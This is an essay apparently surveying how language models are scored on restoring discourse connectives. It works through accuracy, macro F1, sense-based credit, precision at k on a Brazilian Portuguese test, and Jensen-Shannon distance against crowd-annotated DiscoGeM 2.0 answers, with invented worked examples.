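BERT-base used "and" far too much. It got about 9,300 items wrong, and answered "and" on about 4,500 of them. The whole corpus has fewer instances of "and" than that, so most of the model's "and" answers were wrong even if it found every real one. RoBERTa-large made the same mistake about 2,000 times. Models can also overuse a rare connective. ALBERT-base wrongly answered "unless" about 1,700 times, though the corpus has only 95 instances of it.

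Pandia and colleagues suggest that models fall back on "and" because it is a safe guess in many contexts. Near-synonyms can also split the probability between them. In an invented example, a model gives "and" a probability of 0.30, "so" 0.25, "therefore" 0.20 and "thus" 0.15. The three result connectives total 0.60, but the top answer is still "and". If result is the right relation, single-answer accuracy gives the model no credit for putting most of the probability on it.

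Counting only the top answer can also exaggerate the differences between models. *Clarifying Underspecified Discourse Relations in Instructional Texts* (Aktaş and Roth, 2025) studied connectives that editors had added to wikiHow guides. BERT ranked the editor's connective first in about 35% of cases and GPT-2 in 7–8%, but both models ranked it in their top five about 70% of the time.

The overall score also hides failures on rare connectives. "So", "thus" and "therefore" together make up 401 of the 18,459 explicit connectives in PDTB-2. A model could miss all of them and lose only about two percentage points.

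### A ten-item example

Single-answer accuracy can understate one model's ability and overstate another's on the same test. In this invented example, Model A's answers depend on meaning, while Model B answers "and" every time.

| Passage | Writer | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel has a pool, ___ it has a gym. | and | plus |
| She opened the window, ___ a bird flew in. | and | and |
| He sings, ___ his sister plays the piano. | and | while |
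| The road was icy, ___ the school stayed open. | but | yet |
| The soup was cold, ___ he sent it back. | so | so |
| They cancelled the picnic ___ it was raining. | because | since |
| She passed the exam, ___ she had barely studied. | although | though |
| I'll call you ___ the train is late. | if | if |
| Anna drinks tea, ___ Tom prefers coffee. | whereas | but |
| We waited ___ the rain stopped. | until | till |

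All ten of Model A's answers make sense, but only three match the writer's, so it scores 30%. Model B always answers "and", and it also scores 30% because the writer used "and" three times. One of its other answers produces "I'll call you and the train is late", which doesn't make sense. Model B would score about 16% on real newspaper text, where "and" is less common, but a real model that answers "and" only when it is unsure benefits in the same way.

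### Giving every connective equal weight

One remedy is to macro-average over connectives, as Kurfalı and Östling did over senses, so that a model can't do well on common words alone. The usual version averages F1, which for a single connective is

F1 = 2 × correct answers / (times the model chose it + times the writer used it)

Model B chose "and" ten times and was right three times. The writer used "and" three times, so the model's F1 for "and" is 6/13, or 0.46. Its F1 for the writer's seven other connectives is zero, and the average over all eight is about 6%. Model A has an F1 of 0.5 for "and", 1 for "so", 1 for "if" and zero for the other five, which gives an average of 31%.

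Macro-averaging reveals Model B's weakness, but it doesn't help Model A, which still gets no credit for "yet" or "since". Macro-averaging makes almost no difference in the test by Malmi and colleagues, because the 20 options were already equally frequent.

Rare connectives can also make a macro-average unstable. "Therefore" occurs 26 times in PDTB-2 and "and" 3,000 times, so when both have equal weight, one "therefore" item affects the recall part of the score as much as 115 "and" items. Researchers can reduce this instability by leaving out connectives with only a few examples, such as "else", which occurs once. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that the weighting still isn't perfectly equal, because F1 depends partly on how common each class is in the test.

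A reader also needs to know which formula the researchers used, because *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) found two in the literature that are both called macro F1. One averages the F1 scores, as above. The other averages precision (how often the model is right when it chooses a connective) and recall (how many of the writer's uses it finds) across the connectives, then combines the two averages. Suppose the writer used "but" in 900 gaps and "so" in 90, and a model answers "so" everywhere except in 90 of the "but" gaps. Its precision is 100% for "but" and 10% for "so", while its recall is 10% for "but" and 100% for "so". The first formula gives 0.18, because that is the F1 for each connective, while the second gives 0.55, because precision and recall both average 55%. The first is better for connective tests, where the main risk is giving a high score to a model that overuses one connective.

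### Giving credit for the right relation

The other remedy is to accept any connective that signals the right relation. Nie and colleagues describe an early version by Jernite and others, who sorted connectives into groups by hand and had their model predict the group. Pandia and colleagues did something similar with their minimal pairs.

Researchers can score answers on PDTB passages against the annotated senses, as Liu and colleagues did. They looked up each answer in a dictionary of the senses that connectives can have. If the annotated sense is contrast, "by contrast" is correct even if the annotator inserted "in contrast".

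Under this rule, Model A gets all ten items right, as it should. Model B's score also rises. PDTB-2 annotators mostly inserted "and" for conjunction, but they also used it at least once for result and for contrast. If the dictionary lists those three senses, Model B gets credit for the three conjunction items, the cold soup item, and the Anna and Tom item, so it scores 50% without reading any of the text.

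| Score | Model A | Model B (always "and") |
|---|---|---|
| Single-answer accuracy | 30% | 30% |
| Macro-averaged F1 | 31% | 6% |
| Credit for the right relation | 100% | 50% |

An experiment by Dong, Liao and Webber (2024), in *Syntactic Preposing and Discourse Relations*, suggests how much this matters with a real model. They had BERT fill a gap between two sentences in 1,441 passages where the second sentence opened with a phrase such as "On balance". BERT's top answer could express the annotated sense 44% of the time. When they deleted the first sentence, leaving BERT no information about what the second was related to, the score fell only to 36%. When they accepted an item as correct if any of the top five answers fitted, the same deletion lowered the score from 89% to 85%.

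This is partly because BERT kept proposing the same versatile words. "And" was among its top five answers for 1,149 of the passages with both sentences, and for 991 with the second sentence alone. The count for "because" dropped from 191 to 28, as one would expect with no first sentence to explain. The opening phrases carry some information about the relation, so the 36% isn't all luck. But a score of 44% means much less when the model can get 36% from the second sentence alone.

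Longer connectives such as "in contrast" are less ambiguous, but they don't remove the problem. Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with a passage whose annotated sense is contrast. Their model gives "in fact" a probability of 0.69 and "in contrast" 0.15. "In fact" counts as correct because the dictionary lists contrast as one of its senses. By their counts, only 9 of the 917 uses of "in fact" in PDTB-3 have that sense. A fairer rule might give partial credit according to how often a connective has the annotated sense. For a contrast, "in fact" would then score about 0.01 and "in contrast" would score 1.

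Relation credit also takes more work than single-answer accuracy, because people have to annotate the senses first. And it can give credit for a word that doesn't fit the punctuation, such as "however" in "The road was icy, ___ the school stayed open".

Few PDTB passages have a second recorded sense, so the sense labels don't help much when a passage allows more than one relation. When a passage had two recorded senses, Dong and colleagues accepted either, but Liu and colleagues used only the first.

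Aktaş and Roth found that readers often accept more than one relation, at least in wikiHow guides. For 250 passages, crowdworkers rated the connective that an editor had added and four alternatives chosen to signal different relations. In 82% of the passages, the raters found at least two of the five plausible. One guide advises readers with a double sink to plug the other side with a wet rag. The editor began the next sentence, about using two plungers, with "or". Raters also accepted "then", which turns an alternative method into the next step. A model that answers "then" is marked wrong if the key contains only the relation that "or" expresses.

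The answer key can also be doubtful. In 61 of the 250 passages, the raters didn't judge the editor's connective plausible, yet a model that restored it would get full marks.

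## Accepting any answer that makes sense: the Brazilian Portuguese test

Researchers can also have a person judge the model's answers instead of using an answer key. Wilkens, Zilio and Villavicencio (2023) did this for Brazilian Portuguese in *Assessing linguistic generalisation in language models*. They counted an answer as correct if it made a grammatical, meaningful sentence, even if it changed the writer's meaning. Under this rule, BERTimbau Large's first choice was always correct, but only 54% of its ten highest-ranked answers were.

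### Twelve connectors and one linguist

BERTimbau Large is a version of BERT with 335 million parameters, trained on Brazilian web text. Wilkens and colleagues gave it six grammatical tests, one of them on connectors, their word for connectives. They chose 12 connectors and found sentences containing them in the Corpus Brasileiro, a collection of Brazilian texts. They masked the connector in each sentence and recorded the model's ten highest-ranked words for the gap. These could be any words in the model's vocabulary, because there was no candidate set.

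The other tests turn one sentence into many items by swapping a cue word or phrase. One sentence in the adjective test appears 41 times, each time with a different phrase that the adjective has to agree with. Doing the same for connectors would have meant writing whole new clauses, so the connector test uses five sentences per connector, which is why it is so small.

A linguist then judged whether each proposed word fit the sentence in grammar and meaning. Wilkens and colleagues explain the lenient rule with the sentence "He was speaking while a crowd started to form around him." Replacing "while" with "and", "but" or "because" would change the meaning but leave the sentence plausible. They wanted to know whether the model could produce plausible, grammatical sentences, so they would accept any of these words.

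The linguist even accepted a word that makes a good sentence but isn't a connective. One test sentence originally began with "Contudo" ("However") and said that a process had already been studied in earlier reviews. The model proposed "todo" ("all"), which changes the opening to something like "The whole of this process has already been studied".

### P@1 and P@10

Precision at k, or P@k, is the share of a model's k highest-ranked answers that the judge accepts:

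P@k = accepted answers among the top k / k

The researcher calculates this for each gap and takes the average. If the linguist accepts the words that a model ranks first, second, fifth and ninth for a gap, P@1 is 100% and P@10 is 40% for that gap. P@10 counts all ten words equally, even if the model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the tenth almost none.

BERTimbau's P@1 was 100% for all 12 connectors, but its P@10 varied widely. Each row of the table covers the sentences in which the writer used that row's connector, though any suitable word counted as correct. The last column is calculated from the published percentages.

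| Writer's connector | Meaning | P@10 | Accepted answers, if out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ora | now (in "now..., now...") | 20.00% | 6 |
| caso | if | 26.67% | 8 |
| quando | when | 26.67% | 8 |
| porque | because | 40.00% | 12 |
| conforme | according to | 46.67% | 14 |
| nem | nor | 50.00% | 15 |
| pois | because | 50.00% | 15 |
| se | if | 50.00% | 15 |
| enquanto | while | 66.67% | 20 |
| contudo | however | 86.67% | 26 |
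| portanto | therefore | 90.00% | 27 |
| todavia | however | 96.67% | 29 |
| All | | 54.17% | 195 of 360 |

### How many sentences were there?

The last column doesn't match the paper's description of the test. Wilkens and colleagues report five sentences per connector, which makes 60 sentences and 600 answers. Each connector would then have 50 answers, so each accepted answer would add two percentage points to its P@10. A connector could score 26% or 28%, but not 26.67%. Six of the 12 published percentages are impossible with 50 answers, but all 12 are possible with 30, which would mean three sentences per connector.

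The totals fit this too. The accepted answers add up to 195 out of 360, or 54.17%, which is the published overall figure. Wilkens and colleagues report that 10.77% of the accepted answers were not conjunctions in the traditional sense, which matches 21 out of 195. The totals alone can't settle the question, because 325 out of 600 and 35 out of 325 give the same two percentages. But a mixture of sample sizes doesn't seem to fit. If the six connectors whose percentages allow five sentences had five and the other six had three, the total would be 255 out of 480, or 53.1%.

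Three sentences per connector is therefore the most likely number, although the paper gives no reason for the difference. P@1 would then be based on 36 gaps instead of 60.

The usual error bar is no help with a perfect score. Its width depends on √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of items, and this is zero when p is 1. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the result looks like certainty when it only reflects a small test. An exact method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, instead finds the true accuracy at which a model would get all 36 gaps right only 2.5% of the time:

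p³⁶ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.903

The 95% interval for P@1 therefore runs from about 90% to 100%. With 60 gaps it would start at 94%. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact method too cautious and prefer the Wilson interval, which is approximate, but here it also gives a lower limit of about 90%. The interval for a single connector is much wider, since three right answers out of three are compatible with a true accuracy of only 29%.

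P@10 is also less certain than 360 answers would suggest. The ten answers for one gap aren't independent, because if few words fit the sentence, most of the ten will be wrong. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem with sets of questions about a single reading passage. "Caso" and "se" both mean "if", and the difference between their scores (27% and 50%) may be due to which three sentences were chosen for each.

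### The ceiling on P@10

If only three connectives fit a gap, at least seven of the model's ten answers have to be wrong, so even a perfect model scores 30%. P@k comes from research on search engines, where the same problem arises. *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a textbook chapter from Stanford NLP, gives the example of a query with eight relevant documents, for which even a perfect search engine can only reach 40% on its first 20 results. According to the chapter, P@k doesn't average well because the number of relevant documents differs from query to query.

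Wilkens and colleagues correctly predicted that connectors would show the largest drop from P@1 to P@10 of all six tests, because the model would run out of words that fit. In the adjective test, the score rose from 77.53% at P@1 to 89.67% at P@10. Portuguese has a great many adjectives, so ten suitable ones are easy to find. BERTimbau therefore scores much higher on adjectives than on connectors at P@10, but lower at P@1.

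The "ora" sentences have the lowest P@10, at 20%. "Ora" comes in pairs, as in "ora ri, ora chora" ("now laughing, now crying"), and Wilkens and colleagues write that nothing else could plausibly fill these gaps. If that were strictly true, P@10 couldn't be higher than 10%, so the linguist must have accepted about one other word per sentence. Still, 20% may be close to the best possible score.

Grammar may explain the low score for "caso". "Caso" and "se" both mean "if", but they require different verb forms, so "if he comes" is either "caso ele venha" or "se ele vier". The verb in a sentence written with "caso" can therefore rule out "se", and also "quando" ("when"), which goes with "vier" too. "Embora" ("although") still fits the verb. "Caso ele venha, começamos às oito" means "If he comes, we start at eight", and replacing "caso" with "embora" changes the meaning to "Although he's coming,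 we start at eight". Only a few words fit the verb in this way, however good the model is.

A fairer score divides by the number of right answers that the model could have given:

corrected P@10 = accepted answers among the top ten / the smaller of ten and the size of the acceptable set

*BEIR* (2021), a benchmark for search systems, uses the same denominator in one of its scores. Here is how the correction works on four invented gaps:

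| Words that fit the gap | Of these, in the model's top ten | P@10 | Corrected P@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 30% | 100% |
| 6 | 3 | 30% | 50% |
| 15 | 9 | 90% | 90% |
| Average | | 40% | 85% |

The second and third gaps have the same P@10, although the model found every suitable word for one and only half for the other. More than ten words fit the fourth gap, so the correction doesn't change its score.

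The corrected score still ignores the order of the answers, so a model that ranks the only three suitable words eighth, ninth and tenth gets 100%. Stanford NLP describes a stricter alternative, R-precision, which is calculated from only the top-ranked answers, taking as many as there are right answers. This model would score zero, because none of its top three words fits.

The published results aren't enough to correct BERTimbau's scores, because the linguist judged only the words the model proposed. For the "quando" sentences, the linguist accepted eight answers. The corrected score would be 8/12, or 67%, if four words fit each of the three gaps, but 8/24, or 33%, if eight did. Treating the accepted answers as the only acceptable ones would automatically give the model 100%, since words it missed could never lower its score. Search researchers address this problem by pooling the top results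 of several systems and judging them all. With connectives, a judge could also try every common one in each gap, since there aren't very many.

### Is the model proficient?

Wilkens and colleagues conclude that BERTimbau "can proficiently generate connectors", because a cohesive word was its top answer in every gap.

The lenient rule behind this conclusion seems reasonable because it doesn't penalise near-synonyms such as "contudo" and "todavia", or "pois" and "porque". Strict scoring is more reasonable when only one word is correct, and Wilkens and colleagues used it in a separate test of idioms such as "pão duro" ("hard bread", meaning a stingy person). BERTimbau Large restored the missing half of the idiom about 52% of the time. This result doesn't show that the model is worse at idioms than at connectors, because the two tests had different scoring rules.

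A human judge can also accept good answers that are missing from a prepared list. Most of the accepted words that weren't traditional conjunctions, such as "finalmente" ("finally") and "também" ("also"), still linked the text. Rejecting all 21 of them would lower P@10 only from 54% to 48%.

BERTimbau also tends to rank acceptable words above unacceptable ones, far more than chance would explain. A word picked at random from its top ten would be acceptable about 54% of the time, so the probability of 36 acceptable picks in a row would be less than one in a billion.

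But many of the gaps were too easy to show much more than this. In the "todavia" sentences, the linguist accepted 29 of the 30 proposed words, so random picks from the model's lists would get all three sentences right 90% of the time. In the "ora" sentences, they would do so less than 1% of the time. The "ora" gaps are therefore harder, but they don't test meaning much, because only one word is masked and the other "ora" remains as a hint.

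The sentence that began with "Contudo" ("however") has a more basic problem. "Contudo" links a sentence to an earlier one, but the test item, as Wilkens and colleagues print it, doesn't include the earlier sentence, so one of the two arguments is missing. Nothing in the item shows whether the sentence contradicts what came before or follows from it, and "portanto" ("therefore") would fit just as well. A right answer here shows that the model can supply a word that can open a sentence. "Contudo", "portanto" and "todavia" often link separate sentences, which may be why they have the three highest P@10 scores.

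Even when both arguments are present, the rule can accept the wrong relation. In the invented example "O prefeito renunciou, ___ os protestos continuaram" ("The mayor resigned, ___ the protests continued"), "contudo" ("however") means the protests went on despite the resignation, while "porque" ("because") means they were the reason for it. Both sentences are grammatical and make sense, so both answers would get full marks.

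A stricter judge could accept only words that keep the writer's meaning, such as "todavia" or "mas" ("but") in place of "contudo". This would be unfair if the model saw only the one sentence, because it would have to guess what the writer meant. Giving the model more of the text would be better. If the next sentence said that even the mayor's departure hadn't satisfied the crowd, "porque" would no longer make sense, and even a lenient judge would reject it.

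The results also depend heavily on one linguist, the only judge the paper describes, and the paper gives no measure of how often a second linguist would have agreed. If another linguist had rejected one of the 36 top answers, P@1 would have dropped to 97% overall and to 67% for that connector. Wilkens and colleagues published the judgements with the test sentences, so other people can check them.

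Wilkens and colleagues ran the connector test only on BERTimbau Large. The six grammatical tests produced more than 12,000 answers to judge by hand, so they used only the model that had done best on idioms. Its P@1 on connectors was 100%, so a newer model could not score higher. Multilingual BERT, which had restored only 4–7% of the idioms, would have been a useful comparison. If it also scored 100% on connectors, the test would be too easy to tell a good model from a poor one.

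So I would take "proficiently generate connectors" literally. BERTimbau's first choice nearly always makes a good sentence, but the test gives little evidence that the model recognises how the two arguments are related.

### Later tests of Portuguese models

Some later work on Portuguese offers ways to improve this test but doesn't repeat it. Vieira, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *ALBA*, wrote 800 questions for testing models in European Portuguese. A hundred of these concern discourse, but the tasks they list, such as summarising and changing direct to indirect speech, don't include filling gaps with connectives.

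Their scoring method could still be useful for testing connectives. Experts rated 720 sample answers from 1 to 5, and Vieira and colleagues used the ratings to calibrate a language model as a judge. In one example, a correct explanation of "crocodile tears" gets 5 in European Portuguese but 4 with Brazilian wording. A connective test could use a similar scale, giving full marks to answers that keep the writer's meaning and fewer to answers that make sense but change it. An automatic judge would also make it practical to test many models, if its scores for connectives matched people's.

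*DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a system that labels discourse relations in many languages, using data that includes three Portuguese corpora. This task is almost the reverse of a connective test, because when a relation is explicit, the system can use the connective as a clue.

Antonio (2026), in *A utilização de LLMs para anotação de relações discursivas*, removed that clue by using ten excerpts of spoken Brazilian Portuguese in which no connective marked the relation. Antonio had already asked university teachers how the parts of each excerpt were related, and then asked GPT-5 the same question, telling it to use Rhetorical Structure Theory. In one excerpt, a lecturer describes a theory that the first living things couldn't make their own food, and then a theory that they had to. GPT-5 called this a contrast, and all the teachers had seen the opposition too.

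GPT-5's answers matched the earlier analysis on seven of the ten excerpts. In one of the other three, a speaker says "manipular" ("manipulate") four times when describing work on soya seeds. Nine of the ten teachers thought the repetition showed how long the work took, while GPT-5 classified the four parts as a list. Antonio considered all three differing answers plausible. GPT-5 therefore scores 70% if only answers that match the earlier analysis count, and 100% if any plausible answer does. With only ten excerpts, the 70% is very uncertain, with an exact 95% interval from about 35% to 93%.

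## Scoring against the range of connectives people choose

An answer key can also record how many people choose each connective. Suppose ten people fill a gap, and six choose "because", three "in other words" and one "also". A model that divides its probability about the same way should score better than one that puts all its probability on "because", even though both have the same top answer. P@k doesn't capture this difference because it counts every accepted word equally, however few people chose it.

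### Asking ten people

*DiscoGeM 2.0* (Yung, Scholman and colleagues, 2024) collected answers like these for 12,834 items in four languages: English (5,618), French (2,628), German (2,588) and Czech (2,000). Each item is a pair of arguments from a European Parliament speech or a novel, nearly always with no connective between them. Many of the items are translations of each other. At least ten native speakers answered each item.

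The participants chose from a list of 28 connectives or answered that there was no direct relation. Each connective stands for one PDTB sense, and the researchers looked for connectives with few other meanings. The English list has "nonetheless" for concession, for example, because "but" is too ambiguous. Each sense has only one connective, so people who choose the same sense aren't divided among near-synonyms. Someone who interprets the relation as a result has to choose "as a result", since "thus" and "so" aren't on the list.

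Word order was a problem in German and Czech. Some connectives, such as German "weil", require the verb to move, and people might avoid a connective that made the sentence ungrammatical. Yung and colleagues therefore put the answer box below both arguments and asked which connective expressed the link, even if the words would need rearranging.

The researchers tested the lists on short invented passages, and some connectives were less clear than they had hoped. One German passage was "Sam bought new wall paint. He painted the living room." Only half the participants chose the expected "dann" ("then"). Several chose "hiermit", which was listed in the sense of "thereby" but means "with this" in this passage, so these participants were probably thinking of the paint. The researchers kept "hiermit" because the alternatives were just as ambiguous, and they recommend checking such answers by hand.

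One item, tested in French, was "Michael put on his prom suit. He took a shower." It was meant to imply that the shower came first, but many participants chose a connective of result or purpose. Their reading is reasonable, since someone might well shower because of a new suit.

### When connectives are interchangeable

A list with one connective per sense works best if the connectives it leaves out mean the same thing as the one it includes. Yung, Scholman and Demberg (2021), in *A practical perspective on connective generation*, tested when this is true. They removed the connectives from about 200 *Wall Street Journal* passages in the PDTB, covering 12 kinds of relation. For each passage, ten people chose among five connectives that can all mark the annotated relation. If people keep choosing the writer's connective, the five aren't interchangeable.

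| Writer's connective | Relation | Share who chose it | Most popular alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| for instance | example | 20% | for example (29%) |
| but | concession | 23% | however (33%) |
| thus | result | 23% | as a result (33%) |
| because | reason | 38% | as (35%) |
| even if | concession | 50% | even though (23%) |
| before | time order | 84% | until (14%) |
| until | time order | 90% | before (8%) |

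"But", "however", "though", "still" and "yet" seem to be largely interchangeable, because people chose about the same connectives whichever of the five the writer had used. Their choices were also similar across "thus", "therefore" and "as a result".

Some other concessive connectives are harder to swap. "Even though it rained" implies that it rained, while "even if it rains" leaves open whether it will, and people mostly didn't use one connective in place of the other. Temporal connectives differ even more. "Before" and "until" both mark the PDTB sense Precedence, but "We waited before the rain stopped" doesn't mean the same as "We waited until the rain stopped".

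Whether two connectives are interchangeable can depend on the passage. "Once" and "when" both fit in "the plant can be reactivated quickly ___ the market improves", which is about the future, but only "when" fits in a sentence saying that some controls appeared liberal "___ first introduced". "As long as" was the most popular choice in a passage about a tax office that would accept late returns if people marked them "Hugo", after the hurricane of that name. It would sound wrong in a passage about what a man will do with his new theatre if his actors leave for Hollywood.

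Each row of the table covers only three to nine passages, so the exact percentages are uncertain. However, the differences between "until" and "but" are far too large to be due to chance.

The results also depend on the kind of text. Yung and colleagues first ran the 2021 experiment with 210 passages from TED talks. The most popular choice matched the speaker's connective 72% of the time, compared with 45% for the newspaper passages. The speakers mostly used common connectives such as "and" and "but", while the researchers had deliberately included rarer ones in the newspaper sample.

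The French connectives "parce que" and "car" both mean "because", but linguists have traditionally associated "parce que" with objective causes and "car" with a speaker's reasoning. In *The role of context and age in the use of French causal connectives*, Blochowiak, Zeng and colleagues (2026) removed the connective from 420 excerpts from *Le Monde* and text messages. Three people tried to restore it, with low accuracy and little agreement. GPT-3.5 did worse overall. CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, was right 66.7% of the time after training on 10,000 examples, compared with about 50% for guessing between the two connectives.

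DiscoGeM avoids this problem because its French list has only "parce que". The drawback is that "then" has to stand for every kind of Precedence, including "before" and "until". A model could match people's choices in DiscoGeM perfectly and still confuse "before" with "until".

### Jensen-Shannon distance

Jensen-Shannon distance measures how far a model's probabilities are from the shares of people who chose each connective. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they have no connective in common. With p for the share of people who chose a connective, q for the model's probability and m for the average of p and q, the formula is

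JS distance = √( ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) )

The sums run over all the connectives, and a term counts as 0 if its p or q is 0. The value before the square root is the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

Here are two invented models on the gap from the start of this section:

| Connective | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| because | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| in other words | 30% | 0% | 30% |
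| also | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| JS distance from people | | 0.49 | 0.12 |

For Model A, the averages (m) are 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The first sum is

0.6 log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.15) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.05) = −0.249 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.151

The second has only one term, log₂(1/0.8) = 0.322. Half of each gives a total of 0.236, and the square root is 0.49.

For Model B, the averages are 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15. The two sums are only 0.017 and 0.014, which gives a distance of 0.12. Both models are right by single-answer accuracy, since "because" is their top answer, but Model B is much closer to what people chose.

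The distance doesn't depend on what the connectives mean. Suppose Model C gives "because" 60%, "in more detail" 30% and "also" 10%. Its distance is 0.55, which is worse than Model A's, although "in more detail" is fairly close in meaning to "in other words". The distance would also be 0.55 if Model C had put the 30% on "nonetheless", which means something quite different.

Researchers can reduce this problem by adding up the probabilities within each broader PDTB sense before they calculate the distance. "In other words", "in more detail" and "also" all belong to Expansion, so Model C's distance at the top level is 0. With "nonetheless", which belongs to Comparison, it would be 0.47. But scoring at the top level also hides real mistakes, such as confusing "because" with "as a result", since both belong to Contingency.

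### The same passage in different languages

Yung and colleagues used this measure to compare the languages in DiscoGeM 2.0. To estimate how much answers would vary by chance between groups of people answering the same item in the same language, they drew two random samples from each item's answers. The average distance between the samples was 0.43. Answers to the same item in two different languages were further apart, averaging 0.64 to 0.71 depending on the languages. For randomly paired items, the average was 0.83.

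The figures reported as divergences are almost certainly distances. Even if ten people gave ten different answers to every item, two new samples of ten would have an average divergence of only about 0.39, so 0.43 would be too high for a divergence.

Readers of a translation often see a different relation from readers of the original, in some cases because the translator has changed the text. A passage in Hermann Hesse's *The Glass Bead Game* says that people should recognise opposites as the poles of a unity, and continues "So ist es auch mit dem Glasperlenspiel" ("So it is, too, with the Glass Bead Game"). Five of the ten German readers chose similarity. The published English translation has "Such is the nature of the Glass Bead Game", which leaves out "auch" ("too"). None of the ten English readers chose similarity, and six saw the second sentence as a summary of the first.

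But the answers can differ even when the translation is accurate. Yung and colleagues found another passage, about a woman who looks different in a hat, where the English and German mean the same thing but no English reader chose the same relation as any German reader.

A few participants can also affect the results for a whole language. The Czech answers include a high share of "no direct relation", largely because four people chose it often. Only 37 people answered the Czech items, compared with 90 for German and 87 for French.

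### Typing a connective or choosing from a list

The English answers in DiscoGeM 2.0 came from an earlier version of the corpus, for which the researchers asked the question differently. Participants first typed any connective they liked. If it was ambiguous, they then chose a clearer one that expressed one of its meanings, so someone who typed "while" had to choose between "at the same time" and "in contrast".

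When 76 of the English participants answered 18 of their old items again using the list, the most popular answer changed for only one item. Yung and Demberg (2025), in *On Crowdsourcing Task Design for Discourse Relation Annotation*, then repeated almost the whole English corpus, about 6,500 items, with the list and found a clear difference.

| | Typed first | Chosen from the list |
|---|---|---|
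| Average share of people who gave the most popular answer | 51% | 40% |
| Average number of different answers per item | 4.3 | 6.3 |

The methods had the same most popular answer for only 42.5% of the items. If any answer with more than 20% of the votes counted, they had at least one answer in common for 71% of the items.

People who typed their own connective chose result and conjunction about twice as often as people who used the list. In one item, a speaker in the European Parliament says that some members are worried about interfering in a country's internal affairs, and continues, "Such a concern is misplaced." Here, people who typed a connective most often chose conjunction, as in "also", while people who used the list most often chose reason, as did German, French and Czech readers.

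Yung and Demberg looked at 60 people who had answered many items both ways, and every one of them used a wider range of relations with the list, so the difference isn't due to different participants. The list probably reminded them of relations they wouldn't have thought of. It may also have led some people to choose an unusual connective they didn't fully understand.

A model that overuses "also" will therefore look better against the typed answers than against the list. The change of method also explains much of why English readers seemed to agree with each other more than readers of the other languages did. With the list, the most popular answer received an average of 40% of the choices in English and 41–44% in the other three languages. The method can't explain all of the distance between languages, though, because German, French and Czech readers all used the list and their answers were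 still at least 0.64 apart.

### A small trained model against GPT-4o and Llama 4

Costa and Kosseim used DiscoGeM 2.0 to compare large chat models with small models they trained on the corpus. The small models use RoBERTa for English and XLM-RoBERTa, its multilingual version, for all four languages. Each model takes both arguments as input, and three classifiers then predict the shares of the top-, second- and third-level senses. Each classifier passes its prediction to the next, so a prediction of Contingency can inform the prediction of reason or result. Training a separate model for each level gave worse results, with a third-level distance of 0.589 in English instead of 0.548.

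GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick were given the list of 28 connectives and five examples, and were asked for a probability for each connective. The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the models' probabilities and people's answers, so lower is better.

| Languages | Model | Top level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Small trained model | 0.331 | 0.477 | 0.548 |
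| English | GPT-4o | 0.368 | 0.551 | 0.647 |
| English | Llama-4-Maverick | 0.420 | 0.634 | 0.702 |
| All four | Small trained model | 0.353 | 0.529 | 0.606 |
| All four | GPT-4o | 0.434 | 0.678 | 0.705 |
| All four | Llama-4-Maverick | 0.529 | 0.769 | 0.830 |

The small model was closest to people in every row, although it has about 125 million parameters and Llama-4-Maverick has 400 billion. Combining categories can only reduce the distance or leave it unchanged, as with Model C, so the fact that distances always grow from left to right doesn't show that models are better at broad senses.

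Even a perfect model wouldn't score 0, because ten people are a small sample. Suppose the true shares are 40% for one connective, 20% for another and 10% for each of four more. A model that gave these probabilities would still be about 0.34 away from the answers of ten people, on average. Roughly half of GPT-4o's distance of 0.647 in English could therefore be unavoidable.

GPT-4o did worst in Czech, with a third-level distance of 0.854. Yung and colleagues found a distance of 0.83 between answers to randomly paired items, so GPT-4o's Czech probabilities were hardly related to what people chose. GPT-4o probably understands Czech better than this score suggests. The answer format may be part of the problem, since a model that puts a number in the wrong place in a list of 28 assigns that probability to the wrong connective.

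The English results look better partly because the English answer key is easier to predict from overall frequencies alone. Result and conjunction account for about 45% of the English answers, which people typed first, but only 18–23% of the answers in the other languages. Costa and Kosseim don't report how well a model would score by giving these frequencies for every item, so it's unclear how much the small model learned beyond them.

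The small model also had the advantage of learning from thousands of items how often people choose each connective, while the chat models saw only five items. More recent work suggests that training matters more than size. In *Linguistic Cues for LLM-based Implicit Discourse Relation Classification*, Fan, Strube and Liu (2026) trained large language models to classify implicit relations. These matched or outperformed the existing models, most of which were small ones like RoBERTa.

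Training a model on everyone's answers also seems to help it predict the most popular one. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) trained one version of RoBERTa on the most popular answer to each English item and another on the shares of all the answers. At the second level, the version trained on shares predicted the most popular answer slightly more often (47% of the time compared with 44%) and had a lower divergence from people's answers (0.269 compared with 0.371).

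#### Stated probabilities

The probabilities that the chat models wrote down may differ from those they would assign when filling the gap. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), which compares models' answers with opinion surveys, reports that a model's internal probabilities are usually much more concentrated on a few answers than people's opinions are. It cites an earlier comparison by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which the probabilities that models wrote down came closer to people's answers.

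If this is also true of connectives, reading the probabilities directly would make GPT-4o look more like Model A, and its distance would probably increase. The stated probabilities show how well a model can estimate what a group of readers would choose, which is a different skill from choosing a connective.

### Rating each connective separately

The share of people who choose a connective can be smaller than the share who would accept it. If nine people choose "because" and one chooses "also", all ten might think "also" makes sense. To measure acceptance, researchers have to ask people about each connective separately.

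Aktaş and Roth did this with their 250 wikiHow passages, which came from 4,274 revisions where an editor had added a connective at the start of a sentence and changed nothing else. BERT and GPT-2 generated the four alternatives for each passage. At least four people rated how well each connective fitted, from 1 to 5. The editors' connectives averaged 3.98, compared with 2.98 for the alternatives. A connective counted as plausible if most of its raters gave it 4 or more, and as implausible if most gave it 2.5 or less.

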